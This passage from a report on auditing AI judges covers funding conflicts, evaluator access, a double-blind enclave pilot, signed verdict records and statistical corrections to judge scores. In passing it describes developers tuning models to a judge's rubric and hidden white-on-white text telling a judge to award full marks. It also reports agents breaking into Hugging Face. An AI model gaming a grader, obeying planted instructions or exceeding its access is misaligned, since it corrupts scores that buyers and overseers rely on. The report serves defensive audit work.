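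**The audited party pays.** This is the easiest arrangement to set up, but financial auditing shows how it can fail. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, for a client whose fees it depended on. US law later restricted such consulting, but auditors still depend on clients who can replace them. A firm that wrote a benchmark's grading prompt and then audited the judge would have a similar conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

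Making the fee independent of the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still hope for another contract or fear losing access. Other professions limit how much a firm may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors can stay below such a limit when there are so few large developers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, goes further and states in *We are committed to transparency* that all for-profit AI developers together may provide no more than 10% of its revenue. It also keeps the right to publish insights that don't disclose confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights.

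AVERI accepts credits from the leading developers for using their models, but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Those employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage says, but they may also own shares in them, so an auditor with similar donors should disclose this. An auditor of judges can be stricter about credits, because running the judge is a small part of an audit's cost and there is little reason to accept free use from its maker.

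**A pooled fund pays.** Companies pay into a common fund, and an independent body chooses the auditor. If 30 developers on a leaderboard each paid $4,000 a year, the fund would have $120,000, and no developer could dismiss an auditor who gave it bad news. The developers' interests would also conflict, because one model can rise in a ranking only if another falls. A fund would work less well for safety scores, because all the developers might prefer a lenient judge, and if they controlled the fund together, they could choose a lenient auditor.

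If taxes fund the audit, the auditor has no commercial client, and the audit would take up very little of a budget like the UK institute's. But the auditor would then depend on ministers, whose priorities change, and taxpayers would pay for something AI companies could easily afford. Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay if a regulator funded the audit with a levy on those companies.

Insurers and large customers are another possibility, because they lose money when a score is too generous. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention for this reason but don't recommend any single model, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Until there is better evidence, an operator that pays for its own audit can at least let someone else choose the auditor, publish the contract's main terms and give up any right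 to block the report.

### What existing mandates cover

Most proposals for auditing advanced AI focus on developers and their models. Brundage and colleagues define such an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. The British and American AI institutes test models.

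Such an audit can still cover a judge. A developer's safety claim that is based on a judge's scores is only as good as those scores. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's internal evaluations, and the records that Brundage and colleagues want companies to share include prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of outputs. Anyone commissioning such an audit should state explicitly in the contract that it includes the judge. Otherwise the auditor may rerun the company's evaluation with the company's judge, get the same wrong score and report that the results match.

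An independent leaderboard falls outside this framework because its operator doesn't develop advanced models. An auditor could approve every company in a ranking without examining the judge that ranked them. The operator, the ranked developers or the people who use the scores would have to commission an audit of the judge.

### Matching the auditor to the stakes

The right auditor depends mainly on who is harmed if the score is wrong and how large an error it would take to change the decision. A team that misjudges its own prompt can correct the mistake the following week, but a patient can't reverse a hospital's purchase. A developer that loses first place on a leaderboard by a few points may lose customers because of a bias that only the leaderboard's operator could have measured.

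| What depends on the score | Who should lead the audit | What else to require | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team's choice between two versions of its own product | The team | Some human labels, with another model to suggest suspicious verdicts | The team |
| One organisation's purchase | The buyer, using its own experts | A second labeller from outside the project | The buyer |
| A place on a public leaderboard where the gaps are large | The benchmark operator | Published labels and verdicts, so that academics can repeat the audit | The operator |
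| A narrow lead, or a ranking that includes models from the judge's maker | Academics or a specialist with the full record of verdicts | A test for favouritism towards the judge's own family | A pooled fund |
| A claim that a model is safe to release or fit for medical use | A specialist working with experts in the subject, at about AAL-2 | No consulting for the developer, and a right to publish | Insurers, customers or a public fund |
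| A regulator's decision | A government institute, or a specialist under its supervision | A separate body to review the standard and the audit | Public money or a levy |

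## Giving an outside auditor access without exposing the test or the model

An operator that agrees to an outside audit must still decide what to give the auditor. Many of the tests described so far use records that only the operator has, and some of those records lose their value if the wrong people read them.

### What the auditor needs to see

| Material | What the auditor does with it | What could happen if it leaked |
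|---|---|---|
| The judge's prompt and settings | Reruns the judge as the operator runs it | Developers could tune their models to please the judge |
| The rubric or answer key | Checks whether the criteria are clear and the judge follows them | The answers could end up in training data |
| The evaluated models' answers and the raw verdicts | Recalculates scores and looks for position bias and family favouritism | Readers could work out the private questions |
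| The reference labels, with each labeller's vote | Measures the judge's agreement again | Someone could tune a judge to pass the validation |
| A way to run the judge on new items | Runs the bias tests and compares verdicts with new labels | The judge's maker could see the new items |

The log of raw verdicts should state which judge gave each verdict, when, and in what order it saw the answers. It should also include any responses that the operator's software couldn't read. If the operator supplies only average scores, the auditor can't do most of the bias tests.

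The table doesn't include the judge's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An auditor can swap answers, repeat runs and try new items through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a hosted model.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a closed model. These access levels (ALs) describe what an evaluator can see, unlike the assurance levels (AALs) in the previous section, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

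- **AL1, black-box:** the evaluator sends requests, reads the outputs and gets basic documentation.
- **AL2, grey-box:** the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, the system prompt and the developer's own test results.
- **AL3, white-box:** the evaluator gets the weights, the training data and full development records.

AL1 access to the judge is enough for most of the tests in this report. AL2 access could reduce the computation some of them need. If a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of winning and the other 45%, an auditor who has those probabilities can see that the verdict could easily have gone the other way, without rerunning the comparison dozens of times. This works best when the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, because the reasoning may change between runs. AL3 access to an evaluated model would help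 detect preference leakage, since the model's training data would show whether it had learned from the judge's outputs.

The three levels cover access to a model, but an auditor of a judge also needs the operator's records. An auditor who had the judge's weights but no log of its verdicts couldn't recalculate any published score, so the contract should cover access to both the model and the records.

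Hurel and colleagues also rated the security risks of each kind of access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated permission to modify a model as the most dangerous, and querying a model or reading evaluation data as the least. For evaluation data, the only risk they rated high was accidental exposure. Google supported the project, and the ratings are only indicative, but they suggest that an operator should worry more about careless storage than about a dishonest auditor. The suggested precautions are ordinary ones, such as passwords that expire automatically, logs of the auditor's sessions and a duty to destroy the data afterwards.

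### What each party fears losing

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the conflict a formal definition. *P*ₘ is the information that a model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*ₑ is what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*ₘ is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual-privacy problem exists when

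*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need to know exactly which version of a model it is testing. The owner may want to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, but watching the evaluator's requests would reveal the test questions. An audit of a judge can involve more parties, because different companies may run the benchmark, own the judge and do the audit.

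An evaluator who tests a model through its owner's API sends the owner every question in readable form. Some companies promise not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. An operator that uses a hosted judge also sends the judge's maker each answer to be graded, often with the question and the answer key.

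Developers who can see a judge's prompt can train their models against it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer could use a simpler method. If it knew that a medical rubric gave points for recommending a doctor's visit, it could train its model to recommend one every time. Showing the rubric to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement carries much less of this risk than publishing it.

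Anyone who stole the weights of one of the most advanced models could run it without paying to train it, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that the public can't judge the quality of a secret evaluation. They suggest accrediting evaluators, or keeping only sensitive tests private. Another objection is that a model's owner often knows best how to test it. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Someone auditing a judge can get much of this benefit by discussing the judge's configuration with its operator beforehand,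 while keeping the new labels secret until the judge has given its verdicts.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a way to test a model without showing the questions to the model's owner or the weights to the evaluator. They ran two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI ran one with questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, software for computing on data that organisations don't want to share.

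Both evaluations took place in a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware whose host can't read the data inside. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys when it stops. It also uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the original changes. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one to tell which software is running. This check is called remote attestation.

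An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company that owns the hardware. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. If both can read all the code before it runs, they can see for themselves that it won't reveal their data. But a model's owner may want to hide parts of the code that runs the model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure that allows for this:

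1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any evaluation code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to work with.
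5. Both upload their real material, with the secret parts of their code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's questions were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

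| Material in AVERI's run | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Could see | Could not see |
| Questions | Could not see | Could see |
| The model's responses | Could not see | Could see |
| Detailed grades | Received a confidential report | Could see |

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) confirms that Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the responses either.

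The pilot went well beyond an earlier trial described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In that 2024 trial, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing anything secret. The evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

### Who graded the responses

The pilot didn't test an automated judge. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. Trask and colleagues don't mention a judge running inside the enclave or say how Singapore's institute graded its run. AILuminate normally uses automated judges, which MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* calls "safety evaluator models".

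The distinction is easy to miss because the technical report's general diagram shows the scoring inside the enclave, with only overall results leaving it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's pilot report by Carly Tryens, says that Google received a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published no safety score for Gemini, so the pilot showed that the method works but gave the public no information about how safe the model is.

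The same method should work for auditing a judge, because a judge is also a language model. The judge's maker would load the weights, the operator would load the prompt and rubric, and the auditor would load newly labelled answers. The maker would never see the labels, so it couldn't train the judge to match them. But the auditor would need to receive every verdict, not only the average score as in the diagram, to see which answers the judge had misgraded.

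### What the pilot couldn't verify

AVERI couldn't check all of the code. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so the enclave still contained some proprietary Google code that was neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

An outsider also could not fully confirm what the enclave's operating system contained. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can rebuild the system from the source and get an identical hash.

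Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues say an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. This is less reassuring when the company under evaluation also runs the cloud and vouches for the enclave. In a future audit, a separate company could host the enclave, or the auditor could verify the chip's signature independently.

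These gaps matter most if Google set out to cheat, and nothing suggests that it did. The bigger danger is probably an accident, such as test questions being saved in an ordinary server log that later ends up in a training set. The enclave protects well against that because the questions never pass through Google's usual systems in readable form.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the enclave held the same weights Google sells access to. An auditor could get some evidence of a match by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

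Enclaves can fail too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, lists several known kinds of attack, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes planting fake secrets in prompts to AI services and watching for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such services, then disconnected three companies. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. That doesn't prove that an enclave failed, but auditors shouldn't treat a company's claim to use enclaves as evidence of security.

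Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review, and this expense should fall as organisations reuse contracts and software. However, the pilot's model fitted on one GPU, and larger models would need encrypted connections between many machines.

Demand for this kind of access will probably grow. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's AI testing centre.

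### A signed record of each verdict

An enclave can also produce evidence that an operator used the judge it said it used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) proposes a design for this, intended for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants shouldn't see the rubric, because they could write their proposals to exploit it, but they have a right to know that the agency treated them all alike. Developers whose models are ranked on a leaderboard are in much the same position.

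Before the evaluation, the agency publishes a signed list of hashes, called a reference manifest, for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. The manifest commits the agency to one configuration without revealing it. The enclave then creates a signed record for each application. Applied to a benchmark, the record would contain:

- a hash of the evaluated model's original answer, and another of the cleaned-up version that the judge read
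- a hash of the judge's complete input, including the prompt and rubric
- the verdict and its hash
- a combined hash of the judge model, rubric, prompt template and software, with the chip's signature
- a timestamp from a trusted outside service.

The cleaning removes hidden text, such as a white-on-white instruction for the judge to give full marks. The record lists anything suspicious found during cleaning, so an auditor can see what changed.

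Anyone with the record, the manifest and the chip maker's certificates can then check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, the configuration matches the manifest, the verdict matches its hash, the original answer matches the one on file, and the timestamp is earlier than any dispute. If an operator secretly used an easier rubric for one company's model, the combined hash would no longer match the manifest, and the company's rivals could prove the mismatch without seeing either rubric.

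But a valid record proves only what ran, not that the verdict was right. A judge that always chose the first answer, or that preferred Markdown to plain prose, would still produce valid records. Bicakci acknowledges this and recommends separate checks for bias and quality. Someone also has to read the approved rubric, because a hash can show that the operator didn't change it but not that it is good.

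The design has some practical limits as well:

- **Hosted judges.** The enclave has to measure the judge's weights, so an operator can't create these records for a closed model that it reaches through an ordinary API. The judge's maker would have to run the model in an enclave and supply the attestation. This may become possible, since Miller reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, a service of this kind.
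- **Missing records.** An operator could run a comparison three times and publish only the verdict it liked. Numbering the records inside the enclave would make gaps visible.
- **Control of the manifest.** An operator that keeps its own manifest has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci prefers an independent keeper. The auditor could do this job.
- **Guessing the rubric.** A developer that submits many models can still learn what the judge likes from their scores.

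Bicakci doesn't report a working system, and the cost of running one is unknown. A zero-knowledge proof would give stronger evidence, because it can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs or relying on a chip maker. But producing such proofs for large language models still takes far too much computing to be practical.

### Cheaper ways to give access

Most operators won't need an enclave. The table compares it with three simpler options.

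| Option | What it protects | What the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reading room | The operator's records, which stay on its own computers | That the records are complete | A legal agreement and the auditor's time |
| Held-out sample | The operator's private questions | That the operator grades audit items like any others | New answers and human labels |
| Delayed publication | The test, until the operator retires it | Everything, until publication | Writing a replacement test |
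| Secure enclave | The questions and the weights | The chip maker, and any code that nobody inspected | Legal work and code review |

In a **confidential reading room**, the auditor reads the prompt, rubric and verdicts on the operator's premises or on a locked-down computer, and takes away only statistics and notes. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) warns that such arrangements are hard to scale, because they often involve lengthy legal agreements, a secure facility or limits on what researchers may ask. They can still produce a lot in a short time. According to MINT Research, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded one of the most important questions, how the behaviour arose in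 training.

An auditor of a judge should therefore settle the scope before signing and choose the sample of verdicts itself, rather than accept one the operator has prepared. If the two sides don't trust each other enough for this, a neutral intermediary could read everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this for AI evaluations generally, though both sides would first have to agree on an intermediary.

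An auditor can test the judge on a held-out sample without the operator revealing any of its own questions. The auditor collects new questions and answers, has people label them, and sends them through the operator's judge without the labels. The auditor should mix these items with the operator's normal work so that the operator can't give them special treatment. If the judge runs through its maker's API, the items are no longer secret afterwards, and the next audit needs new ones. A held-out sample also can't show whether the operator calculated its past scores correctly.

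**Delayed publication.** The operator publishes the questions, rubric and verdicts when it retires a test, and anyone can then audit them. To prove that it hasn't changed the files, it can publish a hash of them at the start. It should add a long random string to the files before hashing them, or someone could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm the guess. This option gives outsiders the most to examine, but by the time they find a fault, buyers may have relied on the scores for a year. The judge model may no longer be available by then, so nobody could rerun it. If the operator keeps the same judge prompt for its next test, developers can train their models against it.

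An auditor can use a reading room to check whether the published scores follow from the verdicts, and a held-out sample to check how often the verdicts are right. Together, these should be enough for an ordinary leaderboard. An enclave is worth the extra legal work when the questions are dangerous, as in tests of weapons knowledge, or when the test has to stay secret for years from a company that both makes the judge and competes in the ranking.

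## Correcting the scores and setting the audit's budget

An auditor who has the operator's verdicts and some human labels can estimate what the published score should have been. The estimate depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects).

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The judge passes 630 of the good answers and 60 of the 300 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 69%. An auditor who knows the judge's two rates can work backwards:

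true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70, or 70%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is small because the judge rejected 70 good answers and passed 60 bad ones, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't for a model with a very different share of good answers. If only 30% of a model's answers were good, the same judge would score it at 41%, and if 95% were good, it would score it at 86.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates models whose true pass rate is below a certain threshold and underrates those above it. For this judge, the threshold is 67%.

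A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 might report that 90% of a model's answers are good. The corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%. This judge would report 75% for a model with no good answers and 96% for a perfect one, so the full range of quality covers only 21 points on its scale.

The correction stretches those 21 points back to 100, and the sampling error grows with them. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is 1.9 points on the observed 90% and 8.9 points after the correction. The increase depends on the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Dividing by a *J* of 0.21 multiplies the sampling error by 4.8, while a *J* of 0.70 multiplies it by only 1.4.

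### The cost of having few labels

So far the auditor has known the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates them from labelled answers, which adds more error. Lee and colleagues use this formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

The judge passes a share *p* of *n* unlabelled answers, and *θ* is the corrected share. Specificity, *q*₀, is estimated from *m*₀ bad answers, and sensitivity, *q*₁, from *m*₁ good ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

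Suppose experts label another 200 answers, chosen at random, to measure each judge. For the first judge, the margin on the corrected 70% rises from 4.1 points to 7.8. For the lenient judge it rises from 8.9 points to 21, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 92%. An auditor who ignored the judge and counted the good answers among those 200 would have a margin of about six points in both cases. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge, and not to estimate the model's rate of good answers directly.

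Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, human labels alone gave a more precise result than correcting the scores of any of the seven judges tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone.

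Their paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is a poor basis for a budget because the corrected pass rate in the example is zero, so the method cuts off about half the interval, which would fall below zero. If the same judge had passed 50% of the answers instead of 30%, the formula would require about 880 labels.

### Fourteen lenient judges in Singapore

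The lenient judge's error rates come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore. In it, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then each model judged all of the feedback. Human experts labelled the roughly 6,000 comments that six of the models wrote.

Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge. These failures barely lowered raw accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With that mix, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 is right 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a sensitivity of 0.838 and a specificity of 0.535, would be right only 82% of the time. But its *J* is 0.37, compared with 0.21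 for the other judge, so it is the better choice for an auditor who plans to correct the scores.

The researchers first tried combining the judges. The worst single judge misstated one model's pass rate by 17.6 points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and then to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the verdicts their software couldn't read. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if any four judges reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

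The veto still caught only 31% of the invalid comments. It gave accurate totals because the invalid comments it passed happened to balance the valid ones it rejected for these models, whose true pass rates ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. With the same error rates, it would score a model with a true pass rate of 50% at about 82%.

Jain and colleagues then fitted a regression to all the pass rates at once. Each of the 14 models has an unknown true pass rate, and each of the 14 judges has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, which makes 42 unknowns. Each judge scored every model, giving 196 observed pass rates, and the equation behind the correction formula links each one to the unknowns. The regression estimates the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels.

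Without any labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one labelled model the regression matched the best vote, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement over the veto, but they compare an average error with a worst-case error. Each regression is fitted on five of the six labelled models and tested on the sixth, so its 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six. The labelled models were also very similar. Guessing that each one was as good as the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression seems to help, but it needs a test on models that differ more.

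### When error rates don't carry over

The regression assumes that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it scores. If so, an operator could use one set of labels for the whole leaderboard. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

On mathematics, Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.67 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 when judging Gemma 3 12B. On biology, the figures were 0.53 and 0.18. Favouritism towards its own family can't fully explain the biology gap, because Mistral Large showed the same pattern, with 0.38 and 0.09. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

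An auditor should therefore label some answers from each model and compare the values of *J* before applying the same correction to all of them. If the sample is small, the true values may differ even when the comparison shows no statistically significant difference.

A new version of the same model can cause the same trouble. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates can make a close comparison worse, because the formula divides any change in the judge's errors by the old *J*. The paper also shows why judges help less with comparisons than with single scores. Two versions tested on the same tasks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so human labels alone already compare them efficiently. If the correlation between their results is *r* and the correlation between the judge's errors is *r*ₑ, the judge's benefit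 changes by a factor of (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*ₑ), assuming that the results vary equally for both versions and so do the judge's errors. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, a judge that doubles the value of each human label for a single score raises it by only about 14% for a comparison.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of a small number of human labels. The auditor takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and adjusts it by the average difference between the human and automated verdicts on a random labelled sample. Suppose the lenient judge passes 90% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. In a labelled sample of 200, it passes 182, or 91%, and the experts pass 144, or 72%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 19 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 90 − 19 = 71%.

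A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ at 0 the judge has no influence. The best λ is the covariance of the human and automated verdicts, divided by (1 + *m*/*n*) times the variance of the judge's verdicts, where *m* is the number of labelled answers. For the lenient judge, λ is about 0.4, which gives 72 + 0.4 × (90 − 91) = 71.6%.

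The table compares the margins of error, in percentage points, with 200 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

| Method | Judge with 0.90 and 0.80 | Judge with 0.96 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Correction formula | 7.8 | 20.8 |
| PPI | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| PPI++ | 4.9 | 6.0 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is more precise than the correction formula in large samples, and that no comparable method is more precise than PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail. With the best λ, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone.

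The correction formula is still useful when the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the answers under evaluation. PPI requires a random sample, so it gives a biased result if the auditor has deliberately added bad answers or is reusing labels from an earlier test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula stays accurate in these cases, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the auditor knows only rough limits for those rates, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building those limits into the estimate.

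### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

However many verdicts an operator collects, PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels only so far. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the number of labels needed falls by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between human and automated verdicts. For the two judges in the table, the limits are 1.93 and 1.11.

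Their main result is that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model. In other words, the operator still needs at least half the labels it would need without a judge. The proof assumes that:

- every label and verdict is either pass or fail
- the experts label a random sample of the answers
- the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question
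- the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer.

An example shows why the limit exists. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The auditor still needs people to find out how many of the rejected answers are bad, and the best possible factor is 1.8. As the model's and the judge's accuracy approach 100%, the factor approaches 2.

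Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

High agreement doesn't remove the need for labels either. A judge that agrees with experts 95% of the time could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, which is enough to reverse any gap of less than ten points.

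The last assumption does not hold when judging is much easier than answering, for example when the judge only has to match a short answer to a key. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 8. A good answer key can therefore save far more labels than a better statistical method. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts also helps a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this raised the factor slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

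### Reversing suspicious verdicts

Sometimes an operator has no random sample, only a collection of verdicts that people have confirmed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, published a method for this situation in June 2026. Positive-unlabelled learning works with some confirmed examples and a large pool that mixes good and bad ones. Their version, PUAudit, treats a comparison as positive if the judge preferred the same answer as people did. It works as follows:

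1. A reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences, turns each answer into a list of numbers.
2. Subtracting the losing answer's numbers from the winner's gives a direction, which represents how the winner was better.
3. For each type of question, the method discards confirmed comparisons whose directions are unlike the rest.
4. It matches part of the unlabelled pool to the confirmed comparisons, pairing similar directions and leaving the others unmatched. The size of that part is the judge's estimated rate of agreement with people.
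5. If a comparison matches poorly, the method reverses the judge's verdict.

With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. The largest gain was from 37.6%, which is worse than guessing between two answers, to 63.5%. Reversing every original verdict would have done almost as well, at 62.4%. With Qwen2.5 7B, agreement rose by 1.5 to 6.9 points on four types and fell slightly on the other two. With Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, agreement on one type fell from 64% to 52%.

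To estimate the judge's rate of agreement in step 4, the method also needs some verdicts that people disagreed with, not only confirmed ones. The reward model is also a kind of automated judge, so its biases may replace the original judge's. An auditor could use PUAudit to choose verdicts for people to review, but PPI is safer for correcting a published score.

### A sample budget

Dev and colleagues paid research assistants $60 an hour, and each took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, which comes to $240, or $5 an answer. GPT-4.1 graded the same answers for $0.16 at July 2025 prices. Crowd workers would have cost about $16 an hour, including the platform's fee. But neither the research assistants nor the crowd workers were experts, and the study already had expert labels to check their grades against.

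The budget below is for auditing one model's win rate against a fixed opponent over 1,200 comparisons. It assumes that an expert charges $150 an hour and takes six minutes per comparison, so each label costs $15. It also assumes that each verdict from the AI judge costs one cent, about three times what Dev and colleagues paid.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 200 comparisons | $3,000 |
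| A second expert, to measure disagreement | 50 of the same comparisons | $750 |
| One verdict per comparison | 1,200 verdicts | $12 |
| The same comparisons in the opposite order | 1,200 verdicts | $12 |
| Two repeat runs in both orders | 4,800 verdicts | $48 |
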